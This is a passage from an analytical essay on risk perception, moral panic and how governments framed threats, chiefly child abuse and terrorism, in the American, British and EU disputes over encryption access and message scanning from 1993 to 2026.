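People also fear some dangers more because of the dangers' qualities. A 1978 study by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues, later revisited in Fox-Glassman and Weber's *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), examined how people judge the risks of various activities and technologies. Participants rated each one for qualities such as how new it was and how much control people had over it. The ratings fell into two broad groups. *Dread risk* covers dangers that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal or unfairly distributed, and *unknown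 risk* covers those that seem new, invisible, delayed or poorly understood. Slovic later found that people especially want strict regulation of the dangers they dread.

The theory would be wrong if people's demand for regulation simply followed the number of deaths. It may explain why terrorists and child abusers remained among the horsemen while tax evaders dropped out, because few people dread tax evaders. A new technology also makes a threat less familiar. But the original studies covered hazards such as nuclear power and pesticides, so applying their findings to criminals who use encrypted apps is an extrapolation.

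### When people ignore the odds

Frightened people may know that an event is very unlikely and still want the government to prevent it. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argues that strong emotion focuses people's attention on how bad an outcome would be rather than how likely it is. Accurate statistics might help someone who overestimates the chance of a plane crash because of the availability heuristic, but they are of little use to someone neglecting probability, who accepts that the chance is tiny and still refuses to fly.

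Sunstein's main evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. Some participants said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median answer was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%, which is close to what standard theory predicts. Other participants, who imagined a painful but harmless electric shock, would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of it and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance.

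Showing that odds matter as much to people who are afraid as to people who are not would refute the theory. Sunstein ran a version of this test by asking 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the risk was ten times higher, the average payment rose by 173% if the question described the cancer plainly, and by 81% if it described the cancer in gruesome detail. The difference was in the direction Sunstein expected but was not statistically significant. Even the students who read the plain description were far less sensitive to the odds than standard theory requires, so part of this insensitivity may come from the difficulty of comparing small probabilities.

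A much larger study gives more reason for caution. Rottenstreich and Hsee had also asked 40 people to choose between a kiss from a favourite film star and $50. When the prize was only a 1% chance, 70% chose the kiss, compared with 35% when it was certain. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated this with 7,218 people and found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 47% choosing the kiss at a 1% chance and 51% when it was certain. The repeat tested a pleasant outcome, so it does not refute the result about shocks, but that result came from the same paper as the original kiss experiment. In favour of the effect, *Money does not stink*, an experiment with real consequences, found that people were less sensitive to probabilities when gambling with unpleasant smells than with money.

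If the theory is right, an official who wants to raise concern should describe the worst case and leave out the odds. Sunstein points out that both public-spirited and self-interested officials can do this. Opponents of surveillance can do it too. For example, they can describe a parent whom the police investigate over an innocent bath-time photograph, and not mention how likely such a case is.

### The cyberporn panic of 1995

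Sociologists use the term *moral panic* for the way these reactions combine. Stanley Cohen developed the idea in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of the British reaction to seaside fights between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers. In the sequence Cohen describes, people begin to see a group or activity as a threat to society's values, and the media simplify and exaggerate it. Editors, clergy and politicians condemn it, and recognised experts offer diagnoses and solutions. The authorities then respond, sometimes with a new law that remains after the alarm fades.

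Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned the idea of a moral panic into five criteria in *Moral Panics* (1994). There must be heightened concern, hostility towards the people responsible, wide agreement that the threat is serious, a reaction out of proportion to the harm, and volatility, with alarm rising and falling quickly.

In one well-documented example, the cover of *Time* magazine dated 3 July 1995 showed a small child at a keyboard, eyes wide with horror, under the word "CYBERPORN". According to *Parents, Media and Panic Through the Years*, the subtitle referred to a new study showing "how pervasive and wild it really is". Marty Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote the study, and a student-edited law journal at Georgetown University had published it. *Time* reported that 83.5% of the images in Usenet newsgroups (public discussion boards) were pornographic.

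The figure counted only images in newsgroups, a small part of the internet, so it could be consistent with an estimate, cited in *Census and Property*, that pornography made up about half of 1% of all internet communications. Mike Godwin, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), found that most of Rimm's data came from 68 "adult" bulletin boards. He compared this to judging all print publishing by the adult bookshops of Times Square. *Time* presented the study as both the first of its kind and proof of a trend towards more extreme images, but EFF's *TIME Magazine's Moral Mazes* pointed out that a first measurement cannot show a trend.

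Donna Hoffman, a professor at Vanderbilt University, had raised serious doubts before publication, but the article did not mention them. In *Finding Marty Rimm*, its writer, Elmer-DeWitt (2015), calls it the worst story of his 35-year career and recalls that he sensed the problem while writing but was "too scared of losing my cover slot" to deal with it. He had his own incentive to keep a frightening claim alive, without any request from a politician.

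Senator Charles Grassley entered the study into the Congressional Record and, according to 21stC's *Cyberporn study*, used its findings to justify a bill. *The Barnum of Cyberporn* reports that Senator James Exon, a Democrat, quoted the study's statistics on the Senate floor. Exon and the Republican Slade Gorton sponsored the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to send indecent material to children online or display it where they could see it.

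The study did not create the campaign for the law, however. Rosenberg (1995) noted that week, in *Talking Back to Time*, that the cover appeared during a congressional debate. The Senate had already approved Exon's proposal by 84 votes to 16 on 14 June, almost three weeks before the cover date. Online critics challenged the study in detail within days, and by August Rimm had lost a place on a witness list, according to CMC Magazine's *Masthead* (1995). President Clinton still signed the Act the following February. Its supporters did not need the study because they had wanted the law before they heard of Rimm's work.

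Kingdon's theory therefore explains the law better than moral panic theory does. The episode meets only some of Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criteria. The press and Congress were alarmed, and the claims about scale were exaggerated. But there was no wide agreement, since civil liberties groups and many internet users objected loudly, and the record contains far more about senators, journalists and campaigners than about the fears of ordinary parents. Political support for the law also outlasted interest in Rimm's study, which collapsed within weeks.

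In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down the Act's indecency provisions. The Court accepted that the government had a legitimate interest in protecting children, but the law was vague and suppressed much speech that adults had a right to send and receive. Most websites and discussion groups had no affordable way to check a user's age, and software that let parents block material at home was a less restrictive remedy. Elmer-DeWitt's summary, that the law failed because it left parents no say, covers only part of the Court's reasoning.

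### How much concern is the right amount?

Anyone who calls a reaction a moral panic claims to know how much concern the harm deserved. In 1986 the sociologist P. A. J. Waddington made this objection to a famous account of British alarm about mugging, arguing that critics had no standard for deciding when concern was proportionate and that "moral panic" was therefore mostly a way of dismissing other people's worries. The term "threat inflation" has the same problem, and the Cato Institute chapter concedes that a prudent warning can be difficult to tell from an inflated one, especially when the speaker's job is to warn.

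Goode and Ben-Yehuda reply that an analyst can often spot disproportion without knowing the correct level of concern. The analyst only has to show that people invented or exaggerated the figures, that they ignored a greater harm of the same kind, or that alarm rose while the harm stayed the same. Rimm's study exaggerated its figures, which is evidence of disproportion whatever one thinks about children and pornography.

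That reply works well for particular claims but less well for whole policies, because a sensible law can be based on bad evidence. As a high school student in Atlantic City, Rimm had published a survey reporting that 64% of the students gambled in casinos. Casino operators complained about its flaws, but New Jersey raised its gambling age from 18 to 21, which may have been the right age even if the survey was flawed.

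Scholars disagree more deeply about whether experts should set the standard at all. Slovic has long argued that ordinary people care about things a count of deaths leaves out, such as whether victims chose the risk and whether it falls unfairly on some groups. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) object that expert cost-benefit analysis, the method Sunstein prefers, hides disputes about cultural values behind technical language. Sunstein accepts that such values matter but denies that they explain most of the gap between experts and the public. For example, someone who would pay nearly as much to avoid a 1% chance of a shock as to avoid a 99% chance isn't expressing a different value.

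Voters' views on encryption can involve both moral judgments and predictions. Experts cannot correct a voter who thinks the abuse of one child matters more than the theft of a thousand passwords, because that is a moral judgment. But if the voter also thinks that scanning would catch most abusers, or that it would never flag an innocent family, those are predictions that could be wrong.

Sunstein allows that when people cannot assign probabilities, they may do well to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. That could justify urgency about a technology too new to have a record. It would not settle the dispute over encryption backdoors, because each side can describe a terrible worst case. Supporters can point to an attack that investigators could have stopped if they had read the messages, and opponents to the theft of a key that opens everyone's messages.

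## What records from the encryption disputes show about officials' choices

The memos, emails, testimony and inspectors' reports from the American encryption disputes are the best evidence of what officials wanted and when. They show which worst cases officials chose to present to the public, and occasionally why. But they are a skewed sample, because journalists publish the emails that embarrass someone, campaigners sue for files they expect to be damaging, and agencies black out much of what they release. A few such documents therefore can't show how often officials reason in a particular way. They also can't establish whether a fear was sincere, since an official who dreads an attack might write the same memo as one who merely finds attacks useful.

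### Clipper in public and in private

The Clinton administration called the Clipper Chip programme voluntary when it announced it in April 1993, but two months earlier the FBI had told the White House that a voluntary programme would not work. Staff from the FBI, the Justice Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) wrote in the FBI's briefing *Encryption* (1993) that technical solutions would succeed only if every encryption product contained them, and that legislation making people use government-approved encryption "is required" to ensure this. EPIC, a privacy research group, obtained the briefing under freedom of information law and publicised it in 1995.

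The agencies that designed the policy thought a voluntary chip was inadequate, but the public would not have learned this from the announcement. That doesn't prove the White House lied, since the briefing gave the agencies' view, and the White House said at the launch that it would consider legal limits on stronger encryption as part of a wider review.

The private list of threats was also longer than the public one. *Some FOIA results re Clipper* (Gilmore, 1993) includes declassified Pentagon memos from that spring. In one, the official Ray Pollari listed the people whose communications the government might no longer be able to read: drug traffickers, organised criminals, terrorists, foreign spies and the targets of signals intelligence (the interception of foreign communications). The White House had mentioned only terrorists, drug dealers and other criminals. Pollari noted that the president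 had told officials not to hide law enforcement's access to the keys, and added, "National security officials are not mentioned."

The administration thus left foreign intelligence out of its public case. Perhaps officials thought voters would care more about drug dealers than about intercepted foreign messages. But governments rarely discussed the NSA's work in those years, so habitual secrecy explains the omission about as well.

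Some insiders doubted the government's case. A Pentagon security director who reviewed an NSA draft on export controls complained that its claims lacked support and asked for more empirical evidence. Pollari wrote that it was "too late" to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad, since anyone with a modem could download it. A summary for the deputy secretary of defence, dated three days later, omitted that admission and instead described encryption as widely available but not yet widely used.

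There is also evidence that the fear of crime was sincere. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, quote a classified 1992 report in which the FBI warned that unregulated encryption would create "an electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities". The bureau made this argument in secret, where it could not sway voters, before making it in public. It may still have wanted to impress other agencies.

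Over the next three years, the FBI proposed much the same remedy while its director, Louis Freeh, changed his examples. In March 1995, according to a slide from MIT CSAIL, he warned Congress about "drug cartels, terrorists, and kidnappers". After the Oklahoma City bombing that April, Meeks (1995) reported in *Encrypt At Your Own Risk* that Freeh was campaigning against private encryption and that officials were discussing proposals to make government-certified products mandatory. By September, according to an account posted by Rev. Ben (1995), Freeh was citing arrests for child pornography on America Online and encrypted files from a plot in the Philippines to bomb an American airliner.

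In July 1996, Freeh told a senator that if companies and the public did not widely adopt encryption with stored keys, he would seek a ban on encryption without them, according to a note posted with *Freeh Testimony 7/25/96* (Freeh, 1996). This was close to what the FBI had told the White House in 1993. According to EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*, he made similar remarks after TWA Flight 800 crashed that month, although the cause turned out to be a mechanical failure.

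Freeh's record fits Kingdon's description of officials who keep a solution ready and attach it to whatever is in the news. However, the child pornography arrests and the Philippine plot were both real, and an effective advocate would update his examples anyway.

Clipper failed anyway, after the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw in it in 1994. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes this as the final blow to the chip. The broader policy of storing keys lasted a few years longer. Jarvis and Martin argue that it ended mainly because industry persuaded the government that the policy would damage American technology companies abroad. Only about a fifth of the 55 people they asked for interviews agreed, and they warn that former officials may have been defending their reputations. If Jarvis and Martin are right, frightening examples were not enough to overcome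 opposition from a well-organised industry that expected to lose money.

### Comey and "going dark"

The dispute resumed in September 2014, when Apple and then Google announced that they would encrypt phones by default. FBI director James Comey objected that this would let people "place themselves beyond the law", as Kehl and colleagues recount. He and other officials spoke of "going dark", meaning that investigators could no longer read evidence even with a judge's permission.

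Comey's examples in a speech that October were mostly ordinary crimes, such as murders, drug trafficking and a hit-and-run. By the following July he was leading with the Islamic State, or ISIL. At a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, transcribed in *Going Dark* (2015), he said the group reached about 21,000 English-speaking followers on Twitter and then moved promising recruits to encrypted apps, where the FBI lost sight of them. He compared its messages to a devil on a person's shoulder saying "kill" all day long, and said he was "not trying to scare folks."

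ISIL's online recruitment had grown quickly, so Comey had a good reason to change his emphasis. But officials had wanted broader powers before then. Senator Charles Grassley reminded the witnesses of reports that the FBI and the Justice Department had agreed on legislative proposals in 2012. Those proposals would have expanded a 1994 law that requires telephone companies to build networks that police can tap.

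The officials did not propose a bill at the hearing. Deputy Attorney General Sally Yates said the government wasn't seeking a backdoor "or any other kind of door" and only wanted companies to remain able to comply with court orders. But a company that can always comply must keep some way to read its customers' data, which amounts to a backdoor.

In their written statement, *Deputy Attorney General Sally Quillian Yates and FBI Director James B. Comey*, Yates and Comey also described a lorry driver who kidnapped his girlfriend and repeatedly assaulted her. He claimed that she had consented, but police found a video on his phone that proved otherwise, and a jury convicted him. The case is a powerful example of what a phone can contain, but encryption did not stop the investigation, because the police got into the phone.

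Officials knew they had few such examples. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, told reporters that the bureau had "done a really bad job collecting empirical data", according to The Intercept. An unnamed senior official told the *Washington Post* that the public was still unpersuaded because the government lacked a perfect example, with "the dead child or a terrorist act to point to".

### The Litt email

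In August 2015 Robert Litt, the top lawyer for the American intelligence agencies, emailed colleagues about the prospects for a law on encryption. The *Washington Post* obtained the email, and emptywheel's *What Claims Did the Intelligence Community Make About the Paris Attack* (2016) quotes it more fully. Litt thought "the legislative environment is very hostile today" but that "it could turn in the event of a terrorist attack or criminal event" where encryption could be shown to have hindered investigators. He saw value in "keeping our options open for such a situation".

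Litt's email commented on a White House staff paper about whether to reject a law, postpone one or remain undecided. He advised colleagues not to rule out a law they might later be able to pass, and attached the condition that someone could show encryption had hindered the police. The email shows that a senior official expected a frightening event to change what Congress would accept, and thought the government should be ready. It doesn't establish that he planned to exploit an attack, as people often say.

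Three months later, on 13 November, terrorists killed more than 120 people in Paris. Hackett (2015) reported a week afterwards in *The Great Encryption Debate Flares After Paris Attacks* that Senator Richard Burr had called the attacks a "wake-up call" about encryption and that Senator John McCain had promised legislation. At that point, French officials had presented no evidence that the attackers planned the killings on encrypted services, and early reports suggested that they had used ordinary text messages. CNN reported in December that investigators believed some of the attackers had used encrypted apps, but the senators had spoken before then, without waiting for Litt's condition to be met.

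Bloomberg reported that security officials at a secret White House meeting around Thanksgiving ordered agencies to find ways around encryption. The blog emptywheel, which quotes the report, infers that intelligence officials used the Paris attacks to change the president's policy. The timing fits, but the agencies might have been preparing the order for months, and nobody has published the arguments they made at the meeting.

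### Apple, the FBI and a locked phone

On 2 December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The next day the FBI seized an iPhone 5c that belonged to the employer of Syed Rizwan Farook, one of the attackers. The phone would erase its data after ten wrong passcodes and forced a delay between guesses, so investigators could not simply try every combination.

In February 2016 the government obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would switch these protections off. Apple refused, arguing that the software would endanger other customers' phones if it leaked and that courts could order the same thing again. The public was divided in polls. In late March, before the judge had ruled, the FBI got into the phone with an outside company's help and dropped the case. The Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter's iPhone was delayed* (2018)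 reported that the phone held only information about Farook's work and nothing about the plot.

The FBI's internal conduct in the case is unusually well documented because Hess complained to inspectors about her own division. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) examines whether the bureau had run out of options when it told Congress and the court that it needed Apple's help. The bureau's cryptographic unit handled locked devices in criminal cases, and its remote operations unit worked mainly on national security and used classified tools.

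| Date in 2016 | In public | Inside the FBI |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Comey tells senators that the FBI cannot open the phone | The remote operations chief has not yet contacted his suppliers |
| 11 February | | A manager asks whether "anyone" has "any kind of solution" |
| 16 February | The government obtains an order against Apple | The remote operations chief has just begun contacting suppliers, including one almost 90% of the way to a solution |
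| 1 March | Comey tells Congress that the FBI needs Apple's help | |
| 16–20 March | | The supplier offers its method and demonstrates it |
| 28 March | The government says it has opened the phone | |

The inspectors concluded that Comey's testimony was accurate when he gave it, because the FBI had no working method at the time. But they found that the cryptographic unit had not tried everything. Its chief relied on an engineer's assurance that he had checked with "everybody", and did not ask for names. The unit wanted to know only what its partners already had, and did not ask them to contact their suppliers.

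The chief's reaction to the solution is the most suggestive part of the report. He admitted being frustrated that the case against Apple could no longer go ahead, and asking his colleague why he had brought in the supplier. Hess, who called the phone the "poster child" for the going-dark problem, worried that the chief had known of a solution and kept quiet to win a favourable ruling. EFF (2018) took the report as support for its long-held suspicion that the FBI cared more about the precedent than about the phone.

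The inspectors found no evidence that anyone had hidden an existing method. The search was poor partly because the remote operations chief believed that long-standing policy discouraged the use of classified tools in criminal cases, so he assumed that the phone wasn't his responsibility. The FBI denied any delay and said that the supplier had developed the method on its own. That conflicted with the remote operations chief's testimony that he had asked the supplier to prioritize the work.

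So one manager appears to have wanted the lawsuit more than the data. It would be a mistake to attribute that wish to the whole bureau, because a second manager solved the problem the lawsuit depended on and a third reported her suspicions. The record does support the critics on the narrower point that the FBI did not ask the people most likely to know otherwise before it told a court that only Apple could help.

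### The phones that the FBI counted more than once

Christopher Wray, who succeeded Comey as FBI director, said in several speeches that the bureau had been unable to open about 7,775 devices in the 2017 financial year, despite having legal authority to search them. He called this an "urgent public safety issue", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Admits Overestimating Number of Encrypted Phones it Cannot Access*.

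In May 2018 the FBI withdrew the figure, which drew on three databases and counted many phones more than once. The *Washington Post* put the true number between 1,000 and 2,000, but officials gave no corrected total when they admitted the error, according to *FBI overstated encryption problem with cell phones* (2018). The mistake should have been easy to suspect, because WLRN (2018) reported a count of 650 for the previous year, and the published figures therefore implied a twelvefold rise in a year.

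Pfefferkorn (2018), in *Why Jimmy Can't Count*, cites a report that a contractor had failed to remove duplicates and had counted encrypted apps and files as devices. She leaves open whether anyone did this deliberately, but suggests that staff may not have closely checked a number that helped their cause. The FBI had asked Congress for $21.6 million for its going-dark work that year, and she says it based the request on the inflated count.

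Her suggestion is plausible but can't be proved from the public record. An agency that wanted to deceive people would probably have chosen a lie that was harder to expose. But an error that made the problem look six times smaller would surely have attracted attention sooner.

Even the smaller figure of 1,200 locked phones in a year means 1,200 searches that the law allowed and encryption prevented. Federal investigators also encountered encryption in 68 wiretaps in 2016 and could not read the messages in 53 of them, according to figures cited in EPIC's *FBI Overstated Number of Encrypted Devices it Could Not Access Last Year* (2018). The number of cases is small, but the failure rate is high, and investigators may not seek a wiretap if they expect to learn nothing from it.

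### Cases in which encryption did get in the way

Officials eventually had stronger examples than the lorry driver. In May 2015 two gunmen attacked an event in Garland, Texas. That December, Comey told senators that one of them had exchanged 109 messages with a terrorist overseas on the morning of the attack, and that the FBI still could not read them. Part of the officials' complaint is that nobody knows whether reading the messages in time would have helped.

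The best example involving phones is the December 2019 attack at a naval air station in Pensacola, Florida. The FBI spent months getting into the dead gunman's two iPhones, one of them damaged by a bullet. Attorney General William Barr said the phones "definitively established" the gunman's "substantial ties" to al-Qaeda (Strohm, 2020, *FBI*, Bloomberg). Unlike in San Bernardino, the phones contained something important, and the delay could have let accomplices escape or strike again.

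Pfefferkorn (2020), in *The FBI is mad because it keeps getting into locked iPhones*, draws the opposite lesson, because the FBI got into the devices without Apple's help and Apple had supplied gigabytes of other data. Both readings are reasonable. A backdoor might have saved the FBI months, but the case shows that investigators with enough time and skill could do without one. This is of little help to a local police force that has many locked phones and no such specialists.

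### From terrorism to child abuse

By then the debate had shifted from phones to messages, and from terrorism to child abuse. In March 2019 Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would extend end-to-end encryption across its messaging services. That October Barr, the British home secretary Priti Patel, the Australian home affairs minister Peter Dutton and the acting US homeland security secretary Kevin McAleenan sent Zuckerberg an open letter. They asked him not to go ahead unless Facebook could keep users safe and give authorities access to messages.

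The officials' main evidence was about child abuse. In 2018, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of suspected child abuse, received 18.4 million reports, 16.8 million of them from Facebook. The centre expected to lose about 12 million reports a year if Facebook encrypted its messages. British police credited Facebook's reports with more than 2,500 arrests and with protecting almost 3,000 children in a year.

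The change of threat followed a change in technology. Encrypting Messenger largely stops Facebook from reporting abuse images that pass through its servers, which locking an iPhone does not do. Officials had talked about child abusers before, as Freeh did in 1995 and Yates in 2015, but Facebook's plan gave them a specific and measurable loss to cite. They may also have felt that they had found their "dead child". Like Litt, Barr thought an incident could change opinion on encryption, and he had said publicly that July that a major one could galvanise it at any time.

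The estimate has held up fairly well. Facebook's parent company, Meta, began encrypting Messenger by default in December 2023. Reports to the American centre fell from 36.2 million that year to 20.5 million in 2024. Much of the fall came from companies grouping related reports, but the number of incidents still fell by about seven million. The totals overstate the number of abused children, since many reports concern copies of the same material. Facebook found that copies of six videos made up more than half of the child-exploitation content it reported in two months of 2020. But one new image can be enough for investigators to find a child nobody else knows about.

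In the letter, the ministers asked for more than their main reason required. Detecting known abuse images requires some way of checking messages for them, but it does not require letting police with a warrant read any conversation. The ministers also wanted that access, which would help with every kind of crime. In October 2020 the same three countries and several others repeated the demand in a joint statement, asking companies to provide content "in a readable and usable format", as Waldron and Lesmes report.

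The EARN IT Act, a 2020 bill, is a similar case. Its sponsors denied that it was about encryption. The bill would have set up a commission, led by the attorney general, to write rules for preventing child abuse online. A company that ignored the rules could have lost its legal protection against lawsuits over what users posted. Critics feared that William Barr, then the attorney general, would write a rule against end-to-end encryption.

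The sponsors' records differ. At a hearing in December 2019, Senator Lindsey Graham warned Apple and Facebook that Congress would impose a solution on encryption if they did not find one within a year. In June 2020, three months after introducing EARN IT, he co-sponsored another bill that would have required companies to decrypt data outright. Encryption was almost certainly one of Graham's reasons for backing EARN IT. His main partner on EARN IT, Senator Richard Blumenthal, did not join the other bill. In July the Judiciary Committee added a protection for encryption to EARN IT and then approved it unanimously. The committee's other members still supported the bill after removing much of its threat to encryption, so child protection was probably not just a cover for them. The bill never reached a vote of the full Senate.

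### "No Place to Hide"

The clearest evidence of officials planning how to present a threat comes from Britain. In January 2022 the Home Office funded a campaign called "No Place to Hide", which urged Facebook not to extend encryption until it could protect children. The government paid the advertising agency M&C Saatchi more than £500,000, and several children's charities joined. The campaign told the public that 14 million reports of suspected abuse could disappear each year.

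*Rolling Stone* obtained slides from the campaign's planning stage. The planners noted that most of the public had never heard of end-to-end encryption, so people would be easy to sway. They also advised that the campaign must not start a debate about privacy versus safety. One idea was to put two actors, an adult and a child, in a glass box in a public place and gradually turn the glass opaque.

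Most of this is ordinary advertising. Charities also choose images that provoke strong feelings, and the Home Office openly admitted hiring the agency. The instruction about privacy is harder to defend, because a government that wants informed consent to a policy should welcome debate about its main drawback, yet its contractors treated public ignorance as an advantage. The slides show that somebody planned to frame encryption purely as a danger to children.

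Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, objected to the campaign within days. It said that encryption also protects children, because it keeps criminals from getting at their pictures and location. Meta went ahead with its plan the following year. The European Commission's May 2022 proposal to scan private messages started a much longer dispute over the same arguments.

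### The order that officials tried to hide

The British order to Apple fits the horsemen argument poorly, because officials who pursued access to messages mainly to win votes would want voters to know about it. British law forbids a company that receives such an order from revealing it, and the public learned of this one only because the *Washington Post* reported it in February 2025. The Home Office would neither confirm nor deny that the order existed. It then asked the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance, to keep even the basic facts of Apple's appeal secret. The tribunal refused in April.

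The Home Office may have acted in secret because it didn't need public support. It already had its power over Apple under the 2016 law, and publicity could only have brought opposition and warned suspects. In the other cases officials had to persuade people, because Facebook was free to ignore the 2019 letter and EARN IT needed votes in Congress. This suggests that officials frighten the public when they need its support and otherwise keep quiet. The secrecy is also some evidence of sincerity, since a department that seeks access without an audience presumably wants the access itself.

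The government faced a political fight even though the order was secret, and the opposition that mattered came from abroad. American officials objected that the order covered their citizens' data, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. In October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, covering only British users. Liberty's legal challenge continues.

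## The European Union's message-scanning law, 2022 to 2026

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had no existing power over messaging companies, unlike the British government in its dealings with Apple. To get that power, it needed both the national governments, which meet in the Council, and the elected European Parliament to agree. It therefore had to argue in public that the problem was urgent, and more than four years of votes and leaked minutes show how persuasive that argument was.

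### What the Commission proposed

On 11 May 2022 the Commission proposed a regulation to prevent and combat child sexual abuse. Critics call the proposal "Chat Control". Companies would have to assess and reduce the risk that people used their services to share abuse images or approach children. If a significant risk remained, a national authority could ask a court or an independent official body for a *detection order*. The order would require the company to search its users' content and report what it found to a new EU centre, which would pass credible reports to the police.

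An order could cover known abuse images, new ones, and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child in order to abuse them. Known images are the easiest to find. Software turns each picture into a digital fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with a database of verified material. A new image has no hash on file, so software has to infer from its appearance whether it shows abuse. It also has to infer grooming from the text of a conversation or from signs such as a difference in age. These inferences are wrong far more often than hash matches.

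The Commission made no exception for end-to-end encryption. It praised encryption in the preamble and let companies choose their own technology, but a company that can't read messages on its servers would have to scan them on the user's own device, which is called client-side scanning, or give up the encryption.

The Commission cited 85 million abuse pictures and videos reported by companies worldwide in 2021, and a Council of Europe estimate that at least one child in five suffers sexual violence. Both figures describe a real problem, but neither measures what scanning could prevent. The first counts files, many of them duplicates. The second includes abuse that never leaves a digital trace, much of it by people the child knows.

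According to the Commission, a single company had sent up to 95% of the reports in 2020. This figure was less dramatic but better evidence for mandatory scanning. Other large services presumably had abusers too and weren't looking for them, so a voluntary system let each company decide how much to protect children.

### A survey and a set of adverts

In July 2023, while governments were still divided, the Commission published a Flash Eurobarometer, a quick opinion poll across all member states. It asked people to weigh the ability to detect child abuse against the right to online privacy. The Commission announced that 96% considered detection as important as privacy or more important.

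That headline combines two groups who may want different laws. Someone who thinks detection and privacy matter equally could easily oppose searching everybody's messages. Respondents also had to weigh a goal that nearly everyone shares against an abstract right, which is much easier than deciding whether a company should check the photographs of people nobody suspects. Although the result is good evidence that Europeans want abusers caught, which nobody had disputed, it is weak evidence that they wanted this law.

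That September the Commission paid for adverts on X promoting the proposal in seven countries, including the Netherlands, Sweden and the Czech Republic. The Dutch researcher Danny Mekić, who exposed the campaign, pointed out that these countries' governments had been withholding support. Some adverts cited the Eurobarometer. The Commission also used X's targeting tools to keep the adverts away from people interested in certain political and religious subjects, including Eurosceptic politicians.

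The privacy group noyb complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor, who checks that EU institutions obey data protection law. In December 2024 the supervisor reprimanded the Commission for processing people's political opinions without a legal basis. The reprimand was embarrassing because the EU's Digital Services Act forbids platforms from using such data to target adverts.

The supervisor ruled on the targeting but not on whether the adverts were misleading. The choice of countries suggests that the Commission wanted to put pressure on reluctant ministers through their voters, as the horsemen argument would predict, although commissioners don't stand for election themselves. There is no good evidence that the pressure worked. The Dutch government was still refusing its support two years later, even though the text was by then far weaker.

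Officials also made emotional appeals in meetings closed to the public. A leaked German cable, *COREPER Meeting 5 November 2025* (2025), records the Commission's "forceful appeal" to national ambassadors, which stressed how much police depend on images shared online. Like the FBI's classified warnings in 1992, this is some evidence that officials believed their own argument.

### Three years without a majority in the Council

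Most EU laws need the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the population. Four governments can block a law if they represent more than 35%. Germany alone has almost a fifth of the EU's people, so it needs only a few allies to block a law.

The country that chairs the Council changes every six months, and one chair after another failed to find a majority. Spain gave up on a vote in late 2023. Belgium suggested in 2024 that users of encrypted apps could refuse scanning but would then be unable to send pictures and videos. It took the item off the agenda that June because it lacked the votes. Hungary tried again that autumn and failed. Denmark planned a vote for October 2025 but dropped it after the German government came out against scanning the messages of people not under suspicion.

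On 26 November 2025 the governments finally agreed on a position, after Denmark removed compulsory scanning from the text and instead gave companies permanent permission to scan. eucrim's *CSAM Regulation* notes that the Council kept most of the rest of the 2022 structure, including risk assessments, orders to remove material and the new EU centre.

Even then, some governments thought the text too weak and others too intrusive. In statements attached to the Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2026), Hungary said online abuse was rising "dramatically year by year" and that the text offered no significant progress. Italy objected to letting private and mostly non-European companies carry out mass scanning without proper checks. The Dutch government endorsed the aim and welcomed the removal of mandatory scanning, but refused to support the text because permitting scanning permanently would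 end the periodic reassessment of whether the benefits justified the risks.

The three disputed the method but not the goal. The Commission's framing of the goal succeeded, since every government that opposed a draft stressed its concern about child abuse.

### The temporary rules that came back

In December 2020, a change in EU law extended the confidentiality rules for telephone companies to messaging services and webmail, which made it unlawful for these services to scan private messages. The exception that the governments wanted to make permanent began in August 2021 as a temporary measure. In 2024 the EU extended it to 3 April 2026, and the Commission then asked for two more years.

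The Parliament would extend the exception only on narrower terms. According to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, it wanted the exception to end earlier, in August 2027, and to allow searches for new images or grooming only after someone had reported a specific case. Talks with the governments failed in mid-March. On 26 March members rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, and the exception lapsed a week later.

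Catherine De Bolle, the head of the EU police agency Europol, expressed grave concern the same day, as reported in Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. American figures show that abuse reports linked to the EU had already fallen by 58% in 18 weeks during the gap in 2020 and 2021, when Facebook stopped scanning messages there. The fall is strong evidence that no other source replaces the reports scanning produces, though it does not measure how many children went without help.

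Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced on 4 April 2026 that they would carry on scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*, so the 2026 gap did not repeat that experiment. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, an article for the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, regards this scanning as illegal from April at the latest. The lapse therefore exposed the companies to legal action but did little to protect anyone's privacy or to deprive the police of information.

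In June the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, told national leaders that it was time to move on with the temporary rules. Cyprus, which then chaired the Council, suggested reviving them by passing the expired text as a new law. Cyprus called the need "pressing" in a note to ambassadors, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2026), but admitted that this would be "without precedent" after the Parliament's rejection. It also warned that reviving the rules could make a permanent deal harder to reach.

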